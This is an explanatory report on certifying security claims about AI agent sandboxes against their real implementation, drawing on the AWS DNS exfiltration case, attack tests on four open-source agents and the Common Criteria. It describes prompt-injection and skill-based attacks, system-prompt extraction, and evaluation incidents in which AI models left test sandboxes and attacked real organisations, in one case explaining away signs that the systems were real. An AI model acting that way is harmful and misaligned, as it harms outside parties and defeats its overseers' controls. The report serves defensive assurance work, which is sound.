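# Certifying security claims about AI agent runtimes against their actual implementation

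## What agent runtimes do and what it means to certify them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools to search files, call web services and write programs. The model only produces text. Separate software, called the agent runtime, executes the tool calls and code in that text and controls which files, networks and credentials they can access. Web pages and e-mails that the agent reads can influence what the model writes next, so careful developers treat its code as untrusted and run it in a restricted environment called a sandbox. They then publish isolation claims, which are statements about what sandboxed code cannot reach or affect, for instance that it cannot read the user's other files.

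Buyers, insurers and regulators can seldom check security claims about an agent runtime themselves. Other industries usually address this problem through certification, in which an independent organisation confirms in writing that a product meets stated requirements. The value of a certificate for an agent runtime depends on what the organisation examined, because the claim on the developer's website, the design, the source code, the settings and the machines in use can each be wrong while the rest are right.

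The example throughout is an isolation claim called the storage-only claim: code in the sandbox can exchange data with one named storage service and nothing else. Commercial products make similar claims. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a code interpreter for agents, and AWS's *Resource management* page describes its Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services", with access to the storage service Amazon S3 for data operations. This is looser than the storage-only claim because it names S3 but doesn't specify what else the code can reach.

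### One request through a runtime

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source agents and reduces their common control flow to one short algorithm. Suppose a user of a runtime with a storage-only sandbox types, "Chart last quarter's sales from the file in our storage bucket."

The message reaches the runtime as an event. A gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The runtime then gathers the session's history, any relevant memory and descriptions of the available tools, writes them into a system prompt, and sends that prompt and the user's message to the model. The model replies with a structured request to call the code tool with a Python program as the argument. This request changes nothing outside the model until the runtime parses it and starts the program in the sandbox. The runtime appends the program's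 output to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model, which may request another tool call. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit. The answer goes out through the gateway.

A runtime can stop this request at several places. The gateway can drop the message. The runtime can reject the tool call before executing it. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) decides whether to allow a call, ask the user or deny it based on the tool, its arguments, the runtime's current state and the policy in force. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, Pi, fails every tool call in a reply cut short by the length limit, because truncated arguments can still pass validation. Once the program is running, the operating system can block a file operation, a proxy can block a connection,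 and a credential broker can withhold a key. The runtime can also inspect the output before the model reads it, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes for two of the company's agents.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the decision at the tool call, where the runtime can compare the action with the authority the user delegated. This works well for a call such as "send this e-mail" but badly for generated code, because the runtime sees the program only as text. A ten-line program can assemble a web address that appears nowhere in its source. Once control passes to a subprocess, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the application can neither see nor control what the subprocess does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*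 (2026) gives the general rule that the enforcement boundary determines which operations are visible and which effects the system can block. The storage-only claim therefore has to rely on controls beneath the program. Asking the user is a poor substitute for them, since Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts.

Many runtimes do little to isolate the tools they run. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 agent projects from a list fixed in March 2026. Of these, 17% executed tools directly on the host with no isolation, 45% used only a separate process, 31% used containers, and 7% used WebAssembly, a format that lets the runtime grant a program its capabilities one by one.

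It also matters whether the control loop runs inside or outside the sandbox. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the testing framework stays outside, sending commands into the sandbox but running none of its own logic there. Anthropic first ran the whole loop of its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine. It later moved the loop out and left only code execution inside, because the product froze whenever the machine failed to start. A loop outside the sandbox is harder for sandboxed code to tamper with, but it may also be able to exempt commands from the sandbox. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can let a command run unsandboxed. An evaluator who examines only the sandbox would miss that process.

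### Instructions and controls

A developer can also write the restriction into the prompt, for example "you have no internet access". This affects what the model tends to attempt, but not what a running program can reach. Pirch and colleagues describe the text files that shape an agent's behaviour as suggestions, which later text in the model's context can bypass. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about an agent told never to send e-mails. The instruction makes the model less likely to propose one, but if it does, nothing stops the e-mail from being sent. Even a policy checker is voluntary if the agent can choose not to call it. It enforces the policy only when no action can execute without passing through it.

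*AIRGuard* (2026) measured the difference. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time against the undefended agent, 17% with the security policy in the prompt, and 4% with a guard that checked tool calls outside the model before they took effect. The guard also had a 6% rate of unnecessary intervention ("overdefense"). A 4% attack success rate is good for a guard but too high to support an isolation claim, which states what code *cannot* do. Better-trained models do not close this gap. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark of hostile instructions hidden in content, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% after a hundred adaptive attempts.

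An evaluator can tell the two kinds of measure apart by deleting the sentence from the prompt. If the isolation is real, the deletion does not change what the code can reach. Some developers have replaced prompt instructions with enforcement in the runtime. *Harness Engineering* reports that Mistral's coding agent once relied on the prompt to keep its planning mode from editing files, but the runtime now blocks edits in that mode to every file except a single plan file.

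### What each isolation mechanism relies on

Programs access files, networks and other programs through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls and how much of that kernel the untrusted program can use.

The lightest approach restricts an ordinary process. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux limit what the process can do, and the restriction covers any script or subprocess that a command starts, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. A container also gives the program its own view of the file system, the network and the other processes. With both approaches, the program still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) concludes that ordinary containers are too weak for agents that execute generated code, since one kernel vulnerability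 is enough to escape.

gVisor puts a substitute kernel, running as a normal program, between the container and the host. It answers system calls itself and so exposes less of the real kernel, at some cost in speed for programs that make many such calls. NVIDIA prefers it to a fully shared kernel but regards its guarantees as potentially weaker than those of full virtualisation.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. To reach the host, code that takes over that kernel must still break the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives every agent job its own microVM using Firecracker, a monitor with few simulated devices and boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The isolation claim rests on the processor's virtualisation features, the monitor, and any host software that communicates with the virtual machine. Most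 writers rank microVMs above containers. Seatbelt's place in that ranking is less clear. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for macOS, leaves the comparison open because the answer depends on the attacker assumed.

A separate kernel does not restrict where the program may connect, so developers block all network access except through a proxy, which checks each destination against a list of approved ones. Two gaps are easy to overlook. First, programs look up the numeric address behind a domain name through a separate system, DNS, and a query can itself carry data out, so NVIDIA advises restricting lookups to designated servers. Second, data can leave through an approved domain. After an attack uploaded a user's files through a domain that the product had to allow, Anthropic came to treat approving a domain as granting access to every function reachable there. Similarly,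 a sandbox that can write to a public storage service may be able to write to a stranger's account on it. Whether that breaks the storage-only claim depends on whether "one named storage service" means the whole service or only the customer's own space in it.

Credential brokers keep keys out of the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder. A proxy on the host inserts the real key into one header of requests to exact, pre-approved hosts and strips the key from the replies. Hostile code therefore cannot steal the key, but during the session it can still do whatever the key permits at those hosts.

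These mechanisms depend on one another. AISI classifies isolation on three axes: the tools a model may use, the host it might escape to, and the network. The storage-only claim is about the network, but it also depends on host isolation, because a network filter on the host is only as reliable as the boundary that keeps the code off the host. A filter inside the virtual machine is even more exposed. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine. The guest enforces four of them, while the other two operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an agent gained full administrator rights in the guest.

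### Who vouches for what

The developer builds the runtime and makes the claim. An evaluator examines the runtime, a certification body reviews the evaluator's work and issues the certificate, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. The relying party (a buyer, insurer, regulator or user) acts on the result.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, classifies assessment activities by who performs them. The first party provides the product. A second party, such as a purchaser or a regulator acting for consumers, has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control counts as the first party, so an outside firm's report cited by a developer may be a first-party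 assessment.

People often use "certified" loosely for four different activities. In a self-declaration, the developer states that its own product meets the requirements. In an audit, an auditor gathers information and judges how far an organisation, process or product meets requirements set in advance. In security, evaluation is the technical examination of the product itself, including its design, code and behaviour under test. Certification is a third party's formal statement, after reviewing the evidence, that the product has met the requirements. ISO/IEC calls issuing any such statement "attestation", but in computer security that word means a signed, hardware-rooted statement of which software a remote machine has loaded.

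Certification need not involve a close look at a product. According to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from what was then the international forum for accreditation bodies, people most often associate certification with management system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality. ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent for information security, covers how an organisation manages its security, so a company can hold an accurate certificate for it and still ship a sandbox that leaks.

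### From the published claim to the deployed system

A certificate for an isolation claim has to cover five links, each of which can fail while the other four hold.

| Link | In the storage-only example | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Published claim | "The storage service and nothing else" | Buyers read "limited access" as "no other access" |
| Design | One network route, through a filter that admits the storage service | The designers forget name lookups |
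| Code | The filter and the program that sets up the sandbox | A parsing bug admits an address that the design forbids |
| Configuration | Network mode, permissions and approved destinations | An administrator selects public network access |
| Deployed system | The machines serving customers today | An update replaces the version that the evaluator examined |

Agent runtimes have the familiar gap between design and code. *SideKernel* acknowledges that security depends on the implementation as well as on a technology's theoretical guarantees, but it argues for microVMs explicitly from their architecture. An evaluator who accepted that argument would have checked only the design.

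A single configuration setting can undermine the security of an otherwise sound product. AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration* documents a single required field that can be set to PUBLIC, SANDBOX or VPC (a customer's private network), so the same code can run with or without open internet access. The name of a setting is not a reliable guide to its security either. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, an automated compliance rule, tests whether a customer's interpreter uses a private network mode and marks both PUBLIC and SANDBOX as non-compliant.

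The deployed system can also change when nobody has touched the installation. OpenAI's coding agent Codex takes its prompts and tool modes from a catalogue on the company's servers, and *Harness Engineering* notes that OpenAI can retune them for each new model without updating the client software. Such changes need not affect the sandbox, but they make a matching version number on the user's machine weak evidence that the whole runtime is the one an evaluator examined.

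*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. The rule was written for test environments, but it also applies here. A flawless proof of the network filter's code supports the storage-only claim only as far as someone can show that the customer's agent runs on this code with these settings. A certificate that covers the whole chain therefore has to specify the exact claim, version and configuration. In the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a document called the security target does this.

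## How documented isolation and actual isolation come apart

Isolation claims for AI agents have publicly failed several times since autumn 2025, and three of these failures are documented well enough to show what went wrong. AWS described a network restriction as stronger than the one it had built. Academic researchers attacked four open-source runtimes and found that a list of each runtime's protections was a poor predictor of which attacks would work. Anthropic told its models that a test environment had no internet access when the machines were online.

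### AWS's Sandbox mode

AWS originally advertised the Sandbox mode of its code interpreter as providing "complete isolation with no external access", according to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026). BeyondTrust, a security company, found that code in this mode could still send DNS lookups to servers on the public internet. Lookups can carry data out and their answers can carry data back in, so BeyondTrust's researchers built a two-way connection and used it to send commands to a sandbox and retrieve files from storage that the sandbox had permission to read. AWS now describes the mode as having "limited external network access".

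The network restriction appeared to work from inside the sandbox. The researchers' first attempt at an ordinary connection seemed to fail, and they would not have known that the lookup had escaped if their own server on the internet had not recorded it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* adds that the environment still showed network access as disabled while the researchers were extracting files. If an evaluator had tried to open a web page and then checked the network status, the error and the reported status would both have supported the false claim that the sandbox was isolated.

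AWS runs the interpreter in Firecracker microVMs, for which BeyondTrust praised it, and nothing in the demonstration broke out of one. The usual ranking of microVMs above containers concerns escape to the host, so it had no bearing on this failure. An assessment based on the isolation mechanism would have rated the product highly but been wrong about the network.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. On 13 October, according to the blog haitmg.pl, AWS moved the service from preview to general availability. BeyondTrust gave AWS's security team a fuller demonstration, at its request, on 20 October, and the team confirmed the impact on 22 October. AWS put a first fix into production on 1 November. On 17 November it told BeyondTrust that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. On 23 December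 it said that it would not fix the problem and would instead change its description of Sandbox mode. A week later it scored the severity at 7.5 on the ten-point CVSS scale, down from an initial 8.1, and gave BeyondTrust's researcher a $100 gift card. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel after all on 15 April.

In a public reply that BeyondTrust reprints, AWS said its services were "operating as expected". It wrote that Sandbox mode provides network access "exclusively to Amazon S3", but in the next sentence it made an exception for DNS resolution, which is on so that S3 operations succeed. For complete network isolation, AWS pointed to VPC mode, which takes more work to set up.

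AWS's argument has some merit, because a program that reads from S3 has to find S3's address, but it does not have to find the address of a stranger's server. AWS also shipped a fix, announced a better one and gave the problem a high severity score, which suggests that something was wrong. Since April, Sandbox mode has apparently kept its access to S3 without the open channel, so storage access did not depend on it. The rollback does suggest that closing the channel caused a problem somewhere, though the only explanation BeyondTrust received was "other factors". BeyondTrust sells security products and so has an interest in alarming findings, but AWS reproduced this one twice.

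How much an attacker could have taken depended on the interpreter's role, which is set outside the sandbox and determines which of the customer's AWS resources the interpreter may use. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit let the interpreter read every S3 bucket in the account and gave it full access to every secret in the account's secret store. If a customer had limited the role to a single bucket, an attacker could have taken much less, even though the sandbox would have had the same flaw.

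Closing the lookup channel still left the storage-only claim unsettled. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that the permitted storage access can itself be used to send data out, so the ambiguity in "one named storage service" matters in practice.

### Four open-source runtimes under attack

The AgentCore case concerns one control in one product. Pirch and colleagues tested a wider range of controls to see whether the security mechanisms that developers claim for their agents work in practice. They studied personal assistants like OpenClaw, which run on the user's own machine, take requests by chat message and gain new abilities from add-ons called skills, many of them written by strangers. OpenClaw was released in November 2025, and by May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub and over 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

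The researchers sorted such agents into four groups and took the most popular project from each. OpenClaw represents the feature-rich originals. IronClaw puts security first and runs many of its tools in WebAssembly sandboxes. Nanobot keeps its core loop below 6,000 lines to make it easier to review. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs unmodified OpenClaw inside a container with a network filter.

The researchers installed each runtime in its own virtual machine, completed the set-up and took a snapshot. Before every test they restored that snapshot so that one attack could not affect the next. They started the agent and attached a monitor built on eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs in the kernel. The monitor could watch for the event that an attack was meant to cause, such as a write to a protected file or a packet to a particular address. It also followed the agent's child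 processes and any containers it launched, which a monitor tied to a single process would have missed.

An agent's chat reply is weak evidence of what happened on the machine, and a later step may undo an effect before anyone checks. The kernel monitor therefore recorded events directly, as BeyondTrust's outside server did in the AgentCore case, rather than relying on the system under test to report them.

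Some of the 16 attacks came from a person messaging the agent, and the others came from a malicious skill. The attacker knew the source code and default settings but had no direct access to the host. Because a language model can respond differently to the same input, the researchers gave each attack up to three trials and counted it as successful if any trial worked. This is the right rule for testing an isolation claim, because one success disproves the claim. The table shows the share of applicable attacks that succeeded against each runtime.

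| What the attacks targeted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent code, credentials and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Web access and messaging | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
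| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw failed against all 16 attacks, NemoClaw against 11, and IronClaw and Nanobot against seven each. Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features, so it failed at a higher rate than Nanobot, against seven of 12 applicable attacks compared with seven of 15. Leaving out a feature prevents attacks on it, but is not evidence that the controls on the remaining features work.

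Pirch and colleagues also listed nine protections familiar from operating systems and rated each as absent, partial or full in each runtime. A "partial" rating can mean either that the mechanism protects only some of the attack surface or that it needs extra configuration.

The inventory predicts the attack results best where a protection is missing altogether. None of the four runtimes isolates one user's session from another's, and in all four the attacker obtained another user's data. Even here the prediction is imperfect, because Nanobot withstood two of the five attacks on separation.

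The ratings are less useful where a protection exists. OpenClaw and Nanobot both have a sandbox that is off by default, which is rated as partial protection. The researchers left OpenClaw's sandbox off, and all five attacks on the agent's code, credentials and settings succeeded. They turned Nanobot's on, as its documentation recommends, and all five failed. NemoClaw has the most complete arrangement of the four, with the whole agent in a sandbox, yet an attacker could still extract its system prompt. In IronClaw, an attacker could change the agent's own configuration. Pirch and colleagues attribute both successes to minor mistakes.

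The network results are most relevant to the storage-only claim. IronClaw has a list of approved web addresses for its tools, but an attacker still got the agent to fetch an arbitrary page. NemoClaw, which filters all of the agent's traffic, blocked that fetch. It did not stop the agent from sending an unsolicited message to a third party, presumably because the filter has to let the chat service through. All four runtimes failed to prevent such messages, although their developers had designed them to reply only to people who contact them.

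OpenClaw's developers had written a formal threat model and some policy enforcement, but the runtime failed every test. Pirch and colleagues found "blatant gaps" between the project's documented security roadmap and its code. For example, OpenClaw's audit component looked for one dangerous kind of function call but missed any valid call that wasn't written in one particular layout. An evaluator who read the roadmap as a description of the product would have assumed that unfinished controls were already in place.

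Pirch and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They used recommended default settings where they could because most users would, so an expert might get better results from the same software. They tested each agent with only one chat service. Their attacks are not exhaustive, and they warn that a runtime that blocks all of them is not necessarily secure. They also departed from the defaults for three of the four runtimes by switching off an IronClaw search feature that needed a third-party account, fixing a set-up bug in their copy of NemoClaw, and turning on Nanobot's sandbox. Nanobot's score therefore applies to the configuration its developers recommend, and a user who installs it without turning on the sandbox gets weaker protection.

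The choice of language model matters more than the headline result suggests. The main experiment used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that carried out most instructions without objection. When the researchers repeated the attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the number that succeeded fell from seven to six against IronClaw and from 16 to five against OpenClaw. They concluded that the model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That seems too strong for OpenClaw, although they did little to adapt their prompts to GPT-5.5, and more attacks might have succeeded if they had.

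OpenClaw's controls were the same in both experiments, but the model carried out the attack more readily in one than in the other. An isolation claim has to hold for whatever code the model writes, so 16 is the more informative figure for judging it. An evaluator who tests a sandbox only by asking an agent to misbehave may therefore end up measuring the model's refusals rather than the sandbox's isolation.

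### Anthropic, Irregular and the open network

AWS and the open-source developers were describing their own software. At Anthropic, one company stated the isolation and another built it.

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability partly through capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, supplied some of the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company knew this until Anthropic investigated in July 2026.

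On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs, and it found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's left through a connection that was already open. In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so it was available. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the intrusions.

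Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the July review had missed. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent had overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that has since agreed to investigate. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

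In the four incidents, a model attacked somebody outside the simulation in seven runs, but the network may have been open in far more. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and notes that they usually came after hundreds of steps. A model that can reach its simulated target has little reason to try anything else, so its transcript would look much the same whether or not the network was sealed. The earliest known incident was in January, and nobody noticed the problem until July. A long record of uneventful runs is therefore weak evidence of isolation unless somebody has also tried to connect to the outside.

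The two companies describe the cause differently. Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It acknowledged that either company might have caught the problem by checking the network paths beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. A month later, Anthropic added in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

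Irregular wrote that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". It used the phrase "human oversight" only for its failure to notice that the fictional company's name matched a real domain, but CyberScoop's headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, applies the phrase to the incidents as a whole. Irregular says the public disclosures all come from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

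The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that two other customers, OpenAI and Meta, also disclosed that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests. It quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that Irregular had given no dates, no named owners for the corrective work and no criteria for checking it. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. The criticism seems fair, because Irregular's assurance that it has fixed the problem is another isolation claim, and outsiders can no more check it than they could check the original.

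It is still unclear what the misunderstanding was. Anthropic uses both "misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration", which could be different failures. If Irregular meant the machines to be online, Anthropic's prompt misdescribed an environment that was working as intended, but if it meant them to be offline, a control failed. Irregular's use of "unintentionally" suggests a failed control. However, Irregular also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for realistic tests, so some of its environments may well be online by design. The two companies could easily have misunderstood each other about which ones.

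The false statement in the prompt may also have contributed to the damage. A model that believes it has no internet access has some reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise, and in July this was Anthropic's main explanation for the incidents. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. The models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real and had tended to explain it away. When researchers reran parts of one transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement is therefore part of the explanation, but probably not the largest part.

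Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as statements about the environment. Neither wording blocks a connection, but an instruction does not become false if the network is misconfigured. The problem was not limited to Irregular, as Anthropic also checked recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

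### The kinds of gap to look for

The three cases show five kinds of gap that an evaluator can look for. The table also includes a sixth, a setting that the runtime accepts but ignores, because an evaluator who checked only the documents and settings would miss it.

| Gap | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim too broad | The control works as designed, but the claim covers more than the design | AWS advertised "complete isolation" for a mode in which it had left DNS lookups on |
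| Control absent | Nothing enforces the claim | Anthropic's prompts ruled out internet access, and nothing blocked it |
| Control partial | The control covers some routes and misses others | IronClaw had an approved list for its tools, but the agent could still fetch an arbitrary page |
| Control off by default | The control exists, but the user has to turn it on | Nanobot's sandbox |
| Configuration silently ignored | The runtime accepts a setting and does not apply it | No clear example in these cases |
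| Control changed after documentation | The description was accurate once, or may become so, but does not match the current system | AWS deployed a fix and withdrew it within 17 days |

One behaviour can fit two of these descriptions, and the choice between them affects what gets fixed. AWS treated the open lookups as a claim that was too broad, so it corrected the documentation. BeyondTrust treated them as a partial control and wanted AWS to correct the sandbox. Both readings fit the facts, but corrected documentation helps existing customers only if they reread it. An evaluator does better to establish what the code can reach before discussing whether the developer intended that access.

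When a security claim depends on a control that is off by default, the claim holds only for users who turn the control on. A laboratory that enabled Nanobot's sandbox could truthfully report that Nanobot withstood all five attacks, but a customer who relied on the report without changing the setting would have no sandbox. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents should be secure without special configuration, because ordinary users cannot be expected to know what each setting implies. Until developers adopt secure defaults, the evaluator has to record every setting that the result depends on, including those the documentation only recommends.

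Reading is least likely to uncover a setting that the runtime ignores, since the documentation and the configuration file can both look correct. Suppose an administrator restricts a sandbox to one storage service but misspells the name of the option. The runtime should refuse to start, but if it ignores the unrecognized option, it starts with no restriction, and the file still looks right to anyone who skims it. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, so an evaluator could test for this kind of failure by turning it on under Windows or macOS and seeing whether the agent stops, gives a warning or runs its tools unprotected. In a related failure, the AgentCore sandbox reported no network access while lookups were leaving it, which shows why a runtime's own status report can't replace a test.

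Changes after documentation are a particular problem for hosted services, because customers have no installed version to inspect. AWS first described its Sandbox mode as strongly isolated while lookups were open. The first fix lasted about two weeks at most before it was lost. AWS then weakened the description while lookups stayed open, and finally closed the channel. These changes took less than eight months, and the product name stayed the same throughout. Someone who tested the mode in early November 2025 might have found it secure, but that result would have been out of date by the end of the month. BeyondTrust's account is also partly out of date, since an update at the top records the April fix but the recommendations further down still describe AWS as declining to make one. Test results for a service like this need a date, and customers who rely on them later need a way to find out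 whether the service has changed since.

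## Stating the claim and setting the depth of examination under Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is a procedure for settling what a product's security claim means and how closely to check it. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience as an evaluator to describe how the procedure works and where it goes wrong. An accredited laboratory examines the product against the developer's security target, a national scheme reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate.

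ISO/IEC 15408, the standard behind the procedure, is flexible enough to be misused. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the newest edition of its first part, warns that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can lead to "meaningless evaluation results". A laboratory can examine a weak claim very thoroughly or a strong one superficially, so anyone relying on a certificate has to check the claim and the depth of examination separately.

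### The storage-only claim as a security target

A security target defines the boundary of the target of evaluation. Everything outside that boundary is the operational environment. The developer lists the threats to the product and the assumptions about its environment, then states security objectives for the product and for the environment. The developer then derives functional requirements from the product's objectives. The standard has a catalogue of template requirements for this step.

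For the storage-only claim, the boundary has to include more than the sandbox. The target of evaluation could be version 4.2 of a runtime as configured by its installer, including the microVM monitor, the network filter, the name resolver, the credential broker and the process that decides which commands run in the sandbox. The language model, the processor and the storage service would stay outside. The claim could then be that code in the sandbox can read and write the customer's own bucket on the named storage service and cannot exchange data with anything else. This wording excludes other people's accounts on that service, which the phrase "one named storage service" leaves unclear.

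The table summarizes the rest of the security target. The metadata service in the third row is an internal address from which a cloud machine can fetch information about itself, often including credentials.

| Subject | Threat | What the runtime must do | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Code copies data to a stranger's account on the same service | Admit requests only to the customer's bucket | The storage service enforces its own access rules |
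| Name lookups | Code hides data in a lookup | Answer lookups for the storage service from a fixed list and forward none | The developer keeps the list up to date |
| Metadata service | Code fetches the host's credentials | Block all traffic from the sandbox to that address | The cloud provider offers no second route to the same credentials |
| Other tenants | Code reads another customer's data or signals to another customer's code | Give each sandbox its own virtual machine and wipe it before reuse | The processor keeps virtual machines apart |
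| Administrators | An administrator opens the network by mistake | Log the change and warn that the runtime has left its evaluated configuration | Administrators are competent and honest |
| Default settings | A user never turns the restriction on, or misspells its name | Start with the restriction on, and refuse to start if a setting is unknown | The user follows the installation guide |

The last column needs the closest reading. Evaluators set up their test environment so that the assumptions hold, so every assumption makes the claim easier to certify. Patel notes that each transfer of responsibility to the environment may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate. If AWS had sought a certificate for its Sandbox mode in 2025 with a security target that assumed the surrounding network would control name lookups, the mode could have received an accurate certificate while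 BeyondTrust's channel remained open.

On a hosted service, "administrators" includes both the customer's administrators and the operator's staff. The customer's administrators choose the settings and can usually read the customer's data anyway, so assuming they are honest weakens the security claim only slightly. The operator's staff control the host, and assuming they are honest excludes a threat that some customers care about a great deal. The security target should therefore name the two groups separately.

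Taken literally, "cannot exchange data with anything else" also rules out covert channels, in which two programs signal through something not meant for communication, such as the load on a shared processor. According to *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria manual for evaluators, covert channels are normally relevant to products that must hide their users' activity or keep several security levels apart, and finding them generally takes specialised analysis. A developer who can't support the literal claim should explicitly exclude timing signals, because customers may otherwise assume that somebody looked for them.

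The row on default settings addresses a common problem with certified products. Evaluators reach the evaluated configuration by following the developer's guide, which according to Patel is often a special supplement separate from the ordinary manuals. Administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Some settings are also lost when the machine restarts. If the runtime installs in the evaluated configuration and can report when its settings no longer match, customers are much more likely to get what the laboratory examined.

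### What evaluators examine at each level

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. In the table, "source code" means what the standard calls the implementation representation, which can be something other than source code for hardware.

| Level | What the level adds to the examination | Attacker the product must resist |
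|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Interface description, user guides, independent tests and a search for publicly known vulnerabilities | Basic |
| EAL2 | A basic design description and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | A fuller design, more complete tests and controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | A modular design and a subset of the source code | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Fuller use of the source code, with design descriptions in a restricted, precisely defined notation | Moderate |
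| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security policies and a complete mapping of the source code | High |
| EAL7 | A formal presentation of the high-level design and confirmation of all the developer's test results | High |

A network filter can have a sound design but contain code that parses certain addresses incorrectly and lets them through. An EAL2 evaluator would read that the filter drops all other traffic, try some connections and probably see them fail. An EAL4 evaluator could find the bug by reading the code, if the chosen subset included the address parser. The mathematical methods introduced at EAL6 apply first to a model of the policy, which can be correct even when the parser is faulty.

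Testing is also selective at most levels. From EAL2 to EAL6, evaluators repeat a sample of the developer's tests and devise some of their own. Common Criteria's manual asks them to exercise most interfaces at least once but does not require them to test exhaustively. It suggests attention to unusual features that are prominent in marketing, which for many agent runtimes would include the sandbox. Under the American scheme, which prescribes tests for each requirement, Patel finds that evaluators check requirements one at a time and so can miss faults that arise when two features interact. For example, a filter might block a forbidden address when code requests it directly but allow it after a redirect from the storage service.

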